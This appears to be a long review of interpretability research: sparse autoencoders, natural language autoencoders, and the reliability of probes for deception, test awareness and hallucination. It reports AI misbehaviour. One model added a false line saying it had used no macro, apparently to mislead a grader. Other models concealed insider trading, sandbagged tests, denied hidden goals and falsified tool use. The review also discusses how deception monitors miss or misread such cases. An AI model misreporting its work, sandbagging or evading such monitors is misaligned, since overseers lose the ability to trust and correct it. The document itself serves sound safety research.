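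Peng and colleagues' distinction fits most but not all of the evidence. The DeepMind team made one useful discovery with SAEs. They found a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones very well, but only because it responded to question marks and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference before comparing the methods, which probably helped the ordinary probes as well. Yet Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could also detect dataset flaws without SAEs, for example by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. So SAEs can help to find unknown concepts, but they are not always the best way.

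The version that Peng and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 has a slightly softer title. The original title advised readers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts", and the new one leaves out the quoted phrase.

### How much do unexpected findings matter?

After the DeepMind results came out, Sam Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed what SAEs are for. Marks attributed about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Nanda would attribute nearly all of it to that. Nanda's own position in the exchange was more moderate. He thought that most of the impressive uses of SAEs involved discovery and leaned towards making it the field's central focus, but saw good arguments on both sides.

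Marks saw more value in cases where researchers already know the two possible explanations but have no data that separates them. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts the user will consider correct. If the user is right in every available example, the two produce the same behaviour, and a probe trained on those examples could detect either one.

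As a small demonstration, Marks pointed to a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, partly by relying on gender. Marks and colleagues had looked through the SAE directions that the classifier used, picked out those related to gender and removed their influence. They did not need examples in which gender and profession varied independently. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks conceded that the task was easier than it had seemed.

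Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because researchers could put the same effort into creating data that separates the explanations. Nobody has measured how often that is possible. The percentages are personal estimates, but the disagreement affects what researchers should build. If most of the value comes from surprises, a tool has to reveal features that nobody has guessed. In Marks's cases, the tool only has to separate two features that somebody can already describe.

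### Assumptions in open-ended search

An SAE needs no list of concepts, but its training objective favours some descriptions over others. Suppose a network takes red and blue squares and circles as input. It represents the two colours and two shapes with four perpendicular unit vectors, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The activation for a blue square is then $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$.

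An SAE can reconstruct this exactly with two directions, each with the value 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. It can also use one "blue square" direction, $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$, with the value $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. If the SAE has room for four directions of length 1, training will therefore favour "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" over the four features that the network uses.

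Having fewer directions available can favour separate features instead. Representing 50 colours and 50 shapes separately takes 100 directions, while giving every combination its own direction takes 2,500. The result therefore depends partly on the size the researcher chose for the SAE. A smaller SAE may divide the activations more as the network does, and a larger one may split them into combinations.

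SAEs also represent each activation as a sum of single directions, which builds in something like the strong feature hypothesis. So Engels and colleagues had to group an SAE's directions before the circle of weekdays appeared.

An accurate description of the activations can also include patterns that the network never uses. Suppose a network has two inputs whose values always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes them as independent numbers. Its activations still trace out a curve, and an SAE may learn separate directions for short segments of it, even though no later step in the network depends on those directions.

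Training an SAE on a network with random weights helps show how much of what it finds comes from the data alone. In an early test on Pythia 70M, a small language model, most of the directions from the randomised network fired on more than 10% of all tokens with no obvious pattern, and the clearest ones responded to a single word. The directions from the trained network looked much more meaningful, so its training had added a great deal. But this comparison can't show that the trained network uses every pattern the SAE finds. In another comparison, automated scores for the directions' descriptions were about the same for random and trained networks, possibly because a direction that responds to one word is easy to describe.

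Naming the directions brings back many of the problems of searching for a guessed feature. An SAE can have millions of directions, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which language models write and score the descriptions. In the basic method, a language model compares texts where a direction has a high value with texts where it has a low one, and proposes a description of what the first group has in common. The researchers then check how well this description predicts the direction's values on other texts.

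The comparison texts matter here just as negative examples do for a probe. Peng and colleagues point out that even a generic description may separate a direction's strongest examples from random text, while an overly specific one may miss moderate activations. If the strongest examples for a sport direction all happened to be profiles of athletes, a language model could easily label the direction "athletes", and a test against random text would support that label.

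The average score can also be high when the descriptions explain almost nothing of what an SAE does. The DeepMind team imagined an SAE in which nearly all the directions respond to particular two-word phrases, and only the few others reconstruct the activations. The phrase directions would be easy to describe, so the average score would be very high. The researchers therefore recommend also weighting each direction by how often it fires.

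Some researchers think that this extra decomposition is unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that they can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% were easy to interpret in versions with an improved architecture but the same size and training data.

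If this claim holds up, it is encouraging for the method that led to high-low frequency detectors. But calling a neuron "easily interpretable" means judging that somebody can find a convincing description of it, and Elhage and colleagues learned that such a judgment can miss what the neuron does at lower activations. The claim also has to account for language model neurons like the one Gurnee and colleagues found firing on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Cammarata suggests that many apparently unrelated responses are instances of a more general pattern, and presents this whole account as a working hypothesis.

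### Translating activations into text

Several newer tools produce words instead of a list of directions. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Its training examples pair activations with questions and answers that the researchers generated. Its answers can be much richer than a probe's yes or no, but somebody still has to think of the question. Training also requires cases where the researchers already know what the activations should contain, for instance because they wrote the instructions the other model had just read.

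Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Their method uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second reads only this text and tries to reconstruct the activation. As Anthropic's introduction to natural language autoencoders explains, nobody can check directly whether the text is accurate, so the training counts it as good if it leads to a good reconstruction. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

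$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian. The texts produced from its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the texts consistently mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

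This suggested that the model was treating small cues as signs of the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is a strong case for open-ended search, because the tool led the researchers to an unexpected explanation, which they confirmed with evidence from outside the tool.

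The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's output. Claude was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the text for the end of the first line mentioned a plan to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in this text with a mouse and changed related words to match. They reconstructed an activation from each version, scaled the difference between the two, and added it to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a different rhyme, most often "mouse" or "house". Earlier work with related methods had found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

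But the texts also contain many false statements. One text, describing a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only statements about the passage, which can be compared with the original. These patterns may not hold for statements about the model's reasoning, which are the ones researchers most want to check.

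The training objective can also give a good score to a text that describes what the model has read but not what the model does with it. The second model is a shortened copy of the model under study, so an accurate summary of the original passage should be enough to bring it fairly close to the right activation. The first stage of training makes this mistake more likely, because both models begin by learning from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of passages. That stage alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the style of the summaries persists afterwards.

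Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts by measuring how small changes to a layer's activation affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But the lens outputs a list of tokens, so it suits concepts that have their own word. No single word means "a number that counts people", so a lens might show only "people" or "number" for that feature.

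These tools have become more important as researchers' goals have changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Work on SAEs has continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new version that averages over turns in a conversation.

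Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their writing reveals less. Researchers also have to investigate real incidents in which models attacked computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that combines both problems, from the pre-release audit of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in its code despite an instruction not to, then added a line stating that it had used none. The texts produced from its activations suggested it meant this line to mislead a grader, although it wrote none of this reasoning down.

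## How far can probes for deception and test awareness be trusted?

Many researchers have trained probes for deception, hoping to detect cases like the false statement about the macro. Others have trained probes for test awareness, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. If either kind of probe detects something other than what it is named for, people could trust a model for bad reasons.

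### What a label for "deceptive" may track

Much of the work on deception probes builds on a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each training example combines an instruction with a simple factual statement, which the researchers supply as the model's answer. One instruction begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other asks for a deceptive person instead. Both instructions are paired with the same statement, and the label records which one came before it. The probe's input excludes the statement's last five tokens, so it might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the words that show whether the sentence is true.

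This stops the probe from relying on whether the statement is true, but the two classes still differ in the wording of an instruction. Other ways of making labels have their own problems. The researcher wants to detect an intent to mislead, but the other properties listed in the table could predict the label just as well.

| What the probe may detect | How it gets into the labels | An example that separates it from intent to mislead |
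|---|---|---|
| A false statement | the deceptive examples are false and the honest ones true | an honest mistake |
| An instruction to lie | the prompt asks for deception | a lie that nobody asked for |
| Role-play | the prompt gives the model a character to play | dialogue in a story the user requested |
| Topic | the lies are about weapons or scandals, and the honest answers aren't | an honest answer on the same topic |

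Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on scenarios much richer than the sentences it was trained on. In some, a model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The AUROCs were above 0.96. But the probe also flagged some completely honest answers as deceptive, and Parrack and colleagues later found that similar probes often flag fiction and role-play.

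### Results on other kinds of lying

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. The best result, 0.984, came from a game in which the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false. The worst, 0.374, came from part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know.

In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

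They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But a probe that detected only the instruction would also depend on its wording, so this result doesn't show whether the probes detect intent or just the instruction.

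Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are a better test of a lie detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models, but most of the lies in the test followed an instruction to deceive. On the rest, the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72.

The overall score hid this weakness because it averages over instructed and spontaneous lies together. If a share $s$ of the lies are spontaneous, and the honest answers are the same throughout, then

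$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = (1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{instructed}} + s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{spontaneous}}$$

For the smaller model, about 9% of the lies were spontaneous. With that mix, a detector that scores 0.98 on instructed lies and 0.60 on spontaneous ones would score about 0.95 overall. It would score only 0.60 if every lie were spontaneous, as we'd expect in most ordinary use.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and one trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception. The first figure comes from the best combination of token positions Luikham tried. Probes trained on instructed examples to tell apart fabrication, omission and honesty did worse, correctly identifying only 16% of spontaneous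 fabrications.

Luikham's prompts also stated the truth, which the model might then hide or contradict. A probe applied to the answer could therefore detect a mismatch between the answer and the prompt, whatever the model intended. At the last token before the answer began, even a probe trained on spontaneous deception scored only 0.604. This suggests that the probes respond more to the answer than to a plan, although the model might form its intention only while writing.

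In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate false statements from unexpected ones. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user would expect false statements, and labelled the true statements as lies. On this set, a probe that tracked only truth should score near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as facts and logic, scored about 0.55, so neither description fits them well. The same probes did equally badly on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.

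A single probe trained on all these kinds of truth and lying did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has general truth directions. But a probe can also succeed by adding up several narrower cues, as a "sport" probe can add up neurons for individual sports. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the general direction, the model's answers became slightly worse, while pushing along directions for particular kinds of truth improved them.

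### A benchmark with several kinds of lies

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test transfer more systematically. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested probes on four of these datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1. The table shows AUROCs for a linear probe trained on other examples of lying and for one trained on part of the same dataset.

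| The model lies by | General probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| making a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The general probe uses activations from the answer itself, about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the other probe uses activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because a probe trained elsewhere and applied to the same follow-up question scored no higher than 0.55 on any of the four.

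A score of 0.13 means that the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of comparisons. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler explanation is that these denials resemble refusals, and the probe scores refusals as honest. The 0.95 in the last column is also ambiguous, because a probe that only detected denials would score well if most honest answers in that dataset admit to having the knowledge.

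### Why reliable labels are hard to get

All these scores are valid only if the benchmarks' deception labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal, so a researcher can't label an answer without knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

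We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. A hungry dog that runs to a cupboard probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the beliefs and the goals. In a conversation, the model's only action may also be the statement we're trying to label.

Some deceptive behaviour requires no beliefs about the listener. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the opossum. To test this, a researcher would have to vary the situation, for example by making it clear that Alice already knows the answer. A probe that detects bluffs might not respond to a trained reflex, and testing it only on reflexes would not show how well it detects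 bluffs.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but wrote its answer as a scene from a story, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

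A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They attribute this to a change in Gemini's belief about its own identity, which would make its false answer sincere. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that Gemini was following instructions very closely.

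In another example, from an early version of Liars' Bench, a user said that the correct answer to a question would help them build a biological weapon, and asked for only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The benchmark would count the wrong letter as a lie, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

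Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Liars' Bench labels statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. When a model writes out a plan to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But if every deceptive example contains such a plan, a probe may learn to recognise the written plan and miss deception that the model doesn't write about. If researchers train a false belief into a model, they still have to check that the model holds it.

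Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic ones, but they don't think researchers can check this yet. Their argument is weaker when an agent's actions leave a record, such as a log showing that it never ran a test it reported as passed. The log doesn't show whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, but it proves that the report is false, and a company may want to catch false reports either way.

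### How researchers label test awareness

Asking a model whether it's being tested may suggest that it is. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for test awareness in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. For one probe, they asked the model whether it knew it was being evaluated, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers.

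The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on 400 prompts labelled as tests or real use, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. The best layer was chosen using the same prompts, so the probe's score is probably somewhat too high. On scenarios for testing deception detectors, the probe classified all the insider trading prompts and 94% of the sandbagging prompts as tests. It also classified some real users' maths questions as tests because they looked like benchmark problems.

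The labels in these studies usually record where a prompt came from, whereas the proposed feature is the model's internal representation of its situation. Benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, often with lettered answers, so a probe can score almost perfectly by learning the format.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this by varying a prompt's purpose and format separately. The test questions came from standard benchmarks, and the real-use prompts from people's conversations with chatbots. Devbunova used a language model to rewrite some of the real-use prompts as benchmark questions, and took informal "test" prompts from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

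| Prompt | Probe trained on ordinary data | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal prompt from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chatbot prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot prompt rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was clearly responding to the prompts' format. Rewriting chatbot prompts in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, barely changed the probe's output.

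Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt. The result for informal prompts casts some doubt on this, because the opening line of a dialogue rarely contains any sign of a test. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the datasets and traces of the rewriting. Neither probe classified any prompt from the well-known safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test.

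### Conflicting evidence from 2026

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that models have an internal representation of being tested. They reworded prompts from the 400-prompt set that Nguyen and colleagues used. The rewording often changed the models' answers about whether they were being tested, and one model's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%. Probes trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98.

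Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated the same 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993 using a classifier that only counted words. The "test" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are real requests, often to write something. Rewording may leave that difference in place, so the probes of Nayan and colleagues could be detecting the type of prompt.

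Across 35 models, telling a model that a grader would assess its response reduced its compliance with harmful requests by about 5 percentage points on average. But pushing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B towards the "evaluation" side of the direction made attacks succeed more often. Random directions had no such effect, so the direction does influence behaviour. If it carried the same information as the sentence about the grader, however, we'd expect attacks to succeed less often. This comparison is limited because it sets one model against an average over many.

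Noël also showed how much a probe's score depends on the prompts that define it. The study combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, keeping the task the same. On four Qwen2.5 models, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of $+0.94$ between model size and test awareness. Changing only the description of ordinary use changed the correlation to $-0.82$. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël concludes that researchers can't compare models using a single pair of wordings, but doesn't claim that models lack a representation of being tested.

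A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its responses are a limited check on a probe for test awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on 16 pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. The probes separated benchmark prompts from real ones in all six models tested, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probes' scores were almost unrelated to whether the model's response mentioned a test. This is weak evidence against the probes, because at least 94% of the responses contained no sign of test awareness.

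### When prediction is enough

A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't measure what its name says. A company choosing which conversations to review needs a score that rises with the risk of harm, and it may not matter whether the score reflects intent, role-play or a habit of wording. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a specific behaviour to detect in current models, even if it differs from strategic deception.

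In the best results, probes detect deception accurately. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.98 for politically motivated falsehoods in all but the smallest model tested. For models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, probes caught 94% of the false denials with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

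*AgentDecept* (2026) gives a particularly clear example of a probe detecting deceptive behaviour without reading the deceiver's intentions. The probe was built to detect agents falsifying something while using tools. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of Gemini's actions. The probe still achieved an AUROC of 0.979.

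This argument works when the cases in deployment are similar enough to the labelled ones that the score predicts harm as well as it did on those. A company could reasonably use a probe trained on its own agents' false reports to look for more of them, if the agents, tasks and instructions stay much the same. It would also need to keep checking a sample of cases, including some the probe did not flag.

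A change that seems minor can make a probe fail. The probes in *Telling FIBS* almost perfectly identified false denials when the model was serving a customer on an "enterprise" plan, but caught only 2% of the same kind of denial on a "free" plan, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The labeling may partly explain this, because if training tied the goal to enterprise customers, the model might not represent its denial to a free customer as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related failure. A truth probe trained only on cases where a model complies fails on cases where it deceives, although a probe trained on both can still recover the truth.

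Even when the data match, a monitor with a high AUROC can raise far too many false alarms. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runs contain falsification and each run has one turn. The probe would catch about 57 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch only 19 and still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would then check about 53 false alarms for each real case, up from 35. This might be worthwhile if the harm were severe and each review were quick.

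A probe's name matters most when there are no labelled examples of the harm. If a deception probe actually detects instructions to lie, it may give a low score to a new model that is secretly working against its instructions, because nobody told the model to lie. A developer could then mistake the low score for evidence that the model is following its instructions. Similarly, if a test-awareness probe actually detects lettered answers, a low score on a safety test without them isn't evidence that the model's good behaviour will continue in ordinary use.

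## How can a researcher discover that the guess was wrong?

A developer who doubts that a "deception" probe detects deception can run several checks before relying on it. The table lists them in a practical order, starting with those that need only the existing examples.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the errors | a feature broader or narrower than the guess | a correlated feature that the examples never separate from the guess |
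| Sample every level of activation | a second meaning at lower activations | a rival that rises and falls with the guess |
| Use negatives that share a likely confounder | that confounder | any other confounder |
| Fit rival labels | a description that fits better | descriptions nobody has written labels for |
| Test on data from another source | a cue peculiar to the original data | a cue that both sources share |
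| Repeat the search where the feature can't exist | a result that the method produces by itself | a wrong name for a real feature |
| Predict the neuron from many concepts | several features under one name | concepts missing from the list |

### Reading the errors

Reading a neuron's false positives and false negatives takes little time and often suggests a better name, such as "Canada" for a supposed ice hockey neuron. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the labels.

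Researchers can easily skip checking their guess when a search seems to have worked. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers closely examine directions found without labels, because they have to work out what those directions represent, but rarely question directions found with labels. They also found that looking at a probe's highest-scoring pictures was a poor way to spot spurious cues, and that maps of how much each part of a picture contributed to the score worked better.

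### Looking beyond the strongest activations

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly account for very little of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn. They measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error that also reflects confidence) on each of 50,000 test images.

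The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top 100 for 1.5%. The top 10% of all images accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who looked at only the top 15 images would have missed the animals.

Oikarinen and Weng's measure adds up changes in either direction, so many tiny changes with no consistent meaning could make up much of the total. The strongest examples leave most of a neuron's effect unexplained, but the unexplained part may not have a simple explanation. Reading examples from several bands of activation, from the strongest down to almost zero, is still worthwhile.

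### Separating the guess from its rivals

Once the errors suggest a rival feature, the researcher can collect examples with every combination of the two features. For hockey and Canada, these are Canadian hockey players, other hockey players, other Canadian athletes, and athletes who are neither Canadian nor hockey players. If the groups are the same size, a neuron for Canada fires equally often on hockey players and on everyone else, so it detects hockey players no better than chance.

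A few such examples in the training data help a trained classifier more than they help a difference of class means. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the average still contains almost all of the grass direction, but training can move a classifier's boundary to fit the one picture without grass. In the experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, trained classifiers improved as the number of pictures grew, but differences of means did not.

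The researcher can also label the examples for the rival feature and train a probe to predict those labels from the same activations. Comparing overall accuracy may not show which guess is better. If two sets of labels agree on 95% of the examples, a detector's accuracy on one can differ from its accuracy on the other by at most 5 percentage points, however large the dataset. The informative examples are those on which the labels disagree. In the Othello network, "black" and "mine" disagree whenever White is about to move, which is about half the time, and this helped make the difference between the two linear probes so clear.

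### Testing "hallucination neurons" on other data

A cue that predicts the label in one dataset may be absent from another, so a drop in accuracy on new data can reveal a wrong guess. Such a drop can be hard to interpret, as research on "hallucination neurons" shows.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict when a language model will state something false. They collected correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions from six models and trained a sparse classifier on how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. Using fewer than one neuron in 1,000, the classifier labeled 70% to 84% of answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% when using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

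The classifiers also beat random neurons on biomedical questions, with accuracies between 66% and 76%. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, five of the six classifiers scored at least 72%, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained a classifier on each of six subjects, including law, finance and computer code, and tested each classifier on all six. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no single signature in a model's neurons.

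But they labeled any wrong answer a hallucination, including misjudging the tone of a financial news item or missing a security flaw in code, neither of which involves inventing a fact. The classifiers may have transferred badly because the label covers several kinds of mistake.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) supports this reading. The researchers trained a classifier on each of three sets of factual questions and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was above chance every time, ranging from 0.626 to 0.868. Whatever these classifiers detect seems to be shared by different kinds of factual question, at least in Gemma 3 4B, the only model used for this test.

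Gao and colleagues came to doubt that "hallucination" was the best name for these neurons. When they amplified the neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. They suggest the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. That name fits more of the evidence, though amplifying the neurons might also have made the models worse at noticing problems in a prompt.

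### Would a repeated search choose the same neurons?

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the search singles out particular neurons. They sampled ten answers to each question, kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time, and repeated the search. They then ran five checks. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the selected neurons correlate with neurons the search left out? | 19 of 22 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one |
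| Does the search choose the same neurons from resampled data? | average overlap between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 means identical sets |
| Does a different penalty on the weights favour the same neurons? | between 0% and 25% of them |
| Does suppressing the neurons change the model's answers more than suppressing random ones? | accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons |
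| Do different datasets lead to the same neurons? | two datasets shared four, but no neuron appeared in all three |

The first three results have a common explanation. The search penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. Suppose that two neurons have almost identical activations and their weights in the classifier must have a total of 1. The penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 0.5, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron the search selects. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights is 1 in the first case but only 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight across both neurons and produces a different ranking.

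These checks test whether the selection is unique, not whether the label is right. If two neurons are nearly interchangeable, the label "hallucination" could be right or wrong for both. A search for ice hockey could select the same Canada neuron every time, and the label "ice hockey" would still be wrong.

The suppression test gives more evidence about whether the name is right. If the neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have led to more correct answers, but it led to fewer. Over-compliance fits this result somewhat better, because the scoring counted an explicit refusal as a wrong answer, and a less compliant model might refuse more often. However, the effect was small, and suppressing random neurons produced more than half of it. The significance test compared the altered model with the normal one and did not compare the two sets of neurons.

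The way Cavus and colleagues chose their questions suggests another possible explanation. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably tend to be obscure, so the neurons might be responding to unfamiliar subjects. Popular misconceptions would be a good test, because the model may get them wrong even though the subject is familiar.

### Searching for random labels

Another group of checks repeats the search where the proposed feature can't exist. If the search still succeeds, its success on the real data is weak evidence for the feature.

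In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

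| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large neural network probe does almost as well on meaningless ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since the probe could have memorised which tag each word usually has.

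The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

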